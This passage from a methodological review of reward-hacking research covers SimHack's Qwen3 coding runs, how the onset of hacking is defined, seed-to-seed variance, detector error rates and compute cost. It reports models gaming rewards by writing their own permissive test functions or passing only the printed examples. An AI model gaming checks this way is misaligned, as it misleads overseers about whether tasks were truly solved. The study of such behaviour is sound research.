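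*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has far more repeated runs, with 325 across 33 training recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the training problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. The models, two sizes of Qwen3, wrote programs for coding problems and could earn the full reward through a loophole. In all but 20 runs, a model could write its own test function. In those 20, a program only had to pass the examples printed in the problem.

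Deng and colleagues labeled every answer as correct, hacking or other, and recorded the share H of hacking answers at each training step t. They define the onset of hacking as

onset = the first step t at which H is at least 0.5.

If a run never reaches this level, the onset is set to the last step. This measure shows when hacking became dominant, which a label for the final policy would not show. But a run that stays at 45% hacked answers until the end gets the same value as a run with none.

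The onset varied considerably between runs of the same recipe. The researchers trained the larger model with ten seeds on each of eight recipes, then repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average. The table shows five of the recipes.

| Recipe | Average difference between the medians of two groups of five |
|---|---|
| Problems most prone to hacking last | 44.5% |
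| 32 answers per problem instead of 16 | 40.3% |
| Problems most prone to hacking first | 27.4% |
| Easy problems first | 8.8% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% |

The zero most likely doesn't mean the runs began to hack at the same time. If most runs with the lower learning rate never reached 50%, their onsets would all equal the last step, and so would both medians.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the share of ten training runs, each with a different seed, that ended in hacking or degenerate answers. A share estimated from ten runs is imprecise. If three of the ten ended in hacking, the 95% confidence interval would be 7% to 65%.

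### Errors in the count

A detector finds only the exploits its designers anticipated. For the test-writing loophole, the rules in "SimHack" look for a harmful test function, so a program that fooled the full set of tests in another way would count as correct. The true reward in "Countdown-Code" catches more because it checks whether the original puzzle was solved, however the model passed the test. But this works only because arithmetic is easy to check, and Khalifa and colleagues note that the true reward is often resource-intensive or impossible to compute.

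Even a detector for a known exploit makes mistakes, which matter most when the exploit is rare. Suppose it flags a share a of the exploit-finding runs and, wrongly, a share b of the others. If p is the true share of exploit-finding runs, the share it flags is

f = a × p + b × (1 − p), so p = (f − b) / (a − b).

With a = 90%, b = 5% and p = 5%, the detector flags 9.25% of the runs, almost twice the true share, and more than half of the flagged runs are false alarms. The second formula recovers the 5%, but only if the researchers know both error rates, for example from a sample of runs they labeled by hand.

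Researchers also define the categories differently. If a program solves its problem but also replaces the test with one that accepts any answer, Deng and colleagues count it as a hack because it shows an intent to cheat. Under Khalifa and colleagues' definition, it isn't a hack because the true reward is 1. For the loophole with printed examples, Deng and colleagues count a program that passes the examples as a hack only if it fails every other test, so a program that passes one hidden test out of fifty counts as "other". A different rule would change the count even if the models behaved the same way.

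The cost of computing limits all of these methods, because they need many runs. "SimHack" took about 9,000 hours on A100 GPUs, and one run of the larger model took about 49 hours. If an exploit appears in one run in ten, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29 runs, or about 1,400 hours. Researchers with smaller budgets may train each version only once, and Mendi and Bent (2026) warn in *Why2Speak* that researchers who compare single runs can mistake variation between seeds for an effect of the training objective.

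Deng and colleagues propose replacing some of the compute-heavy runs with a simulation. They fitted a statistical model to ten runs of the smaller Qwen3, which took about 133 processor hours in total, and used it to simulate 100 runs of the larger Qwen3 for each of the eight recipes. The simulated median onset differed from that of five real runs by 11.3% on average, less than the 23.5% difference between two groups of real runs. The simulation tracks only the shares of correct, hacking and other answers, so it can estimate when a known exploit will take over but can't reveal a new one.
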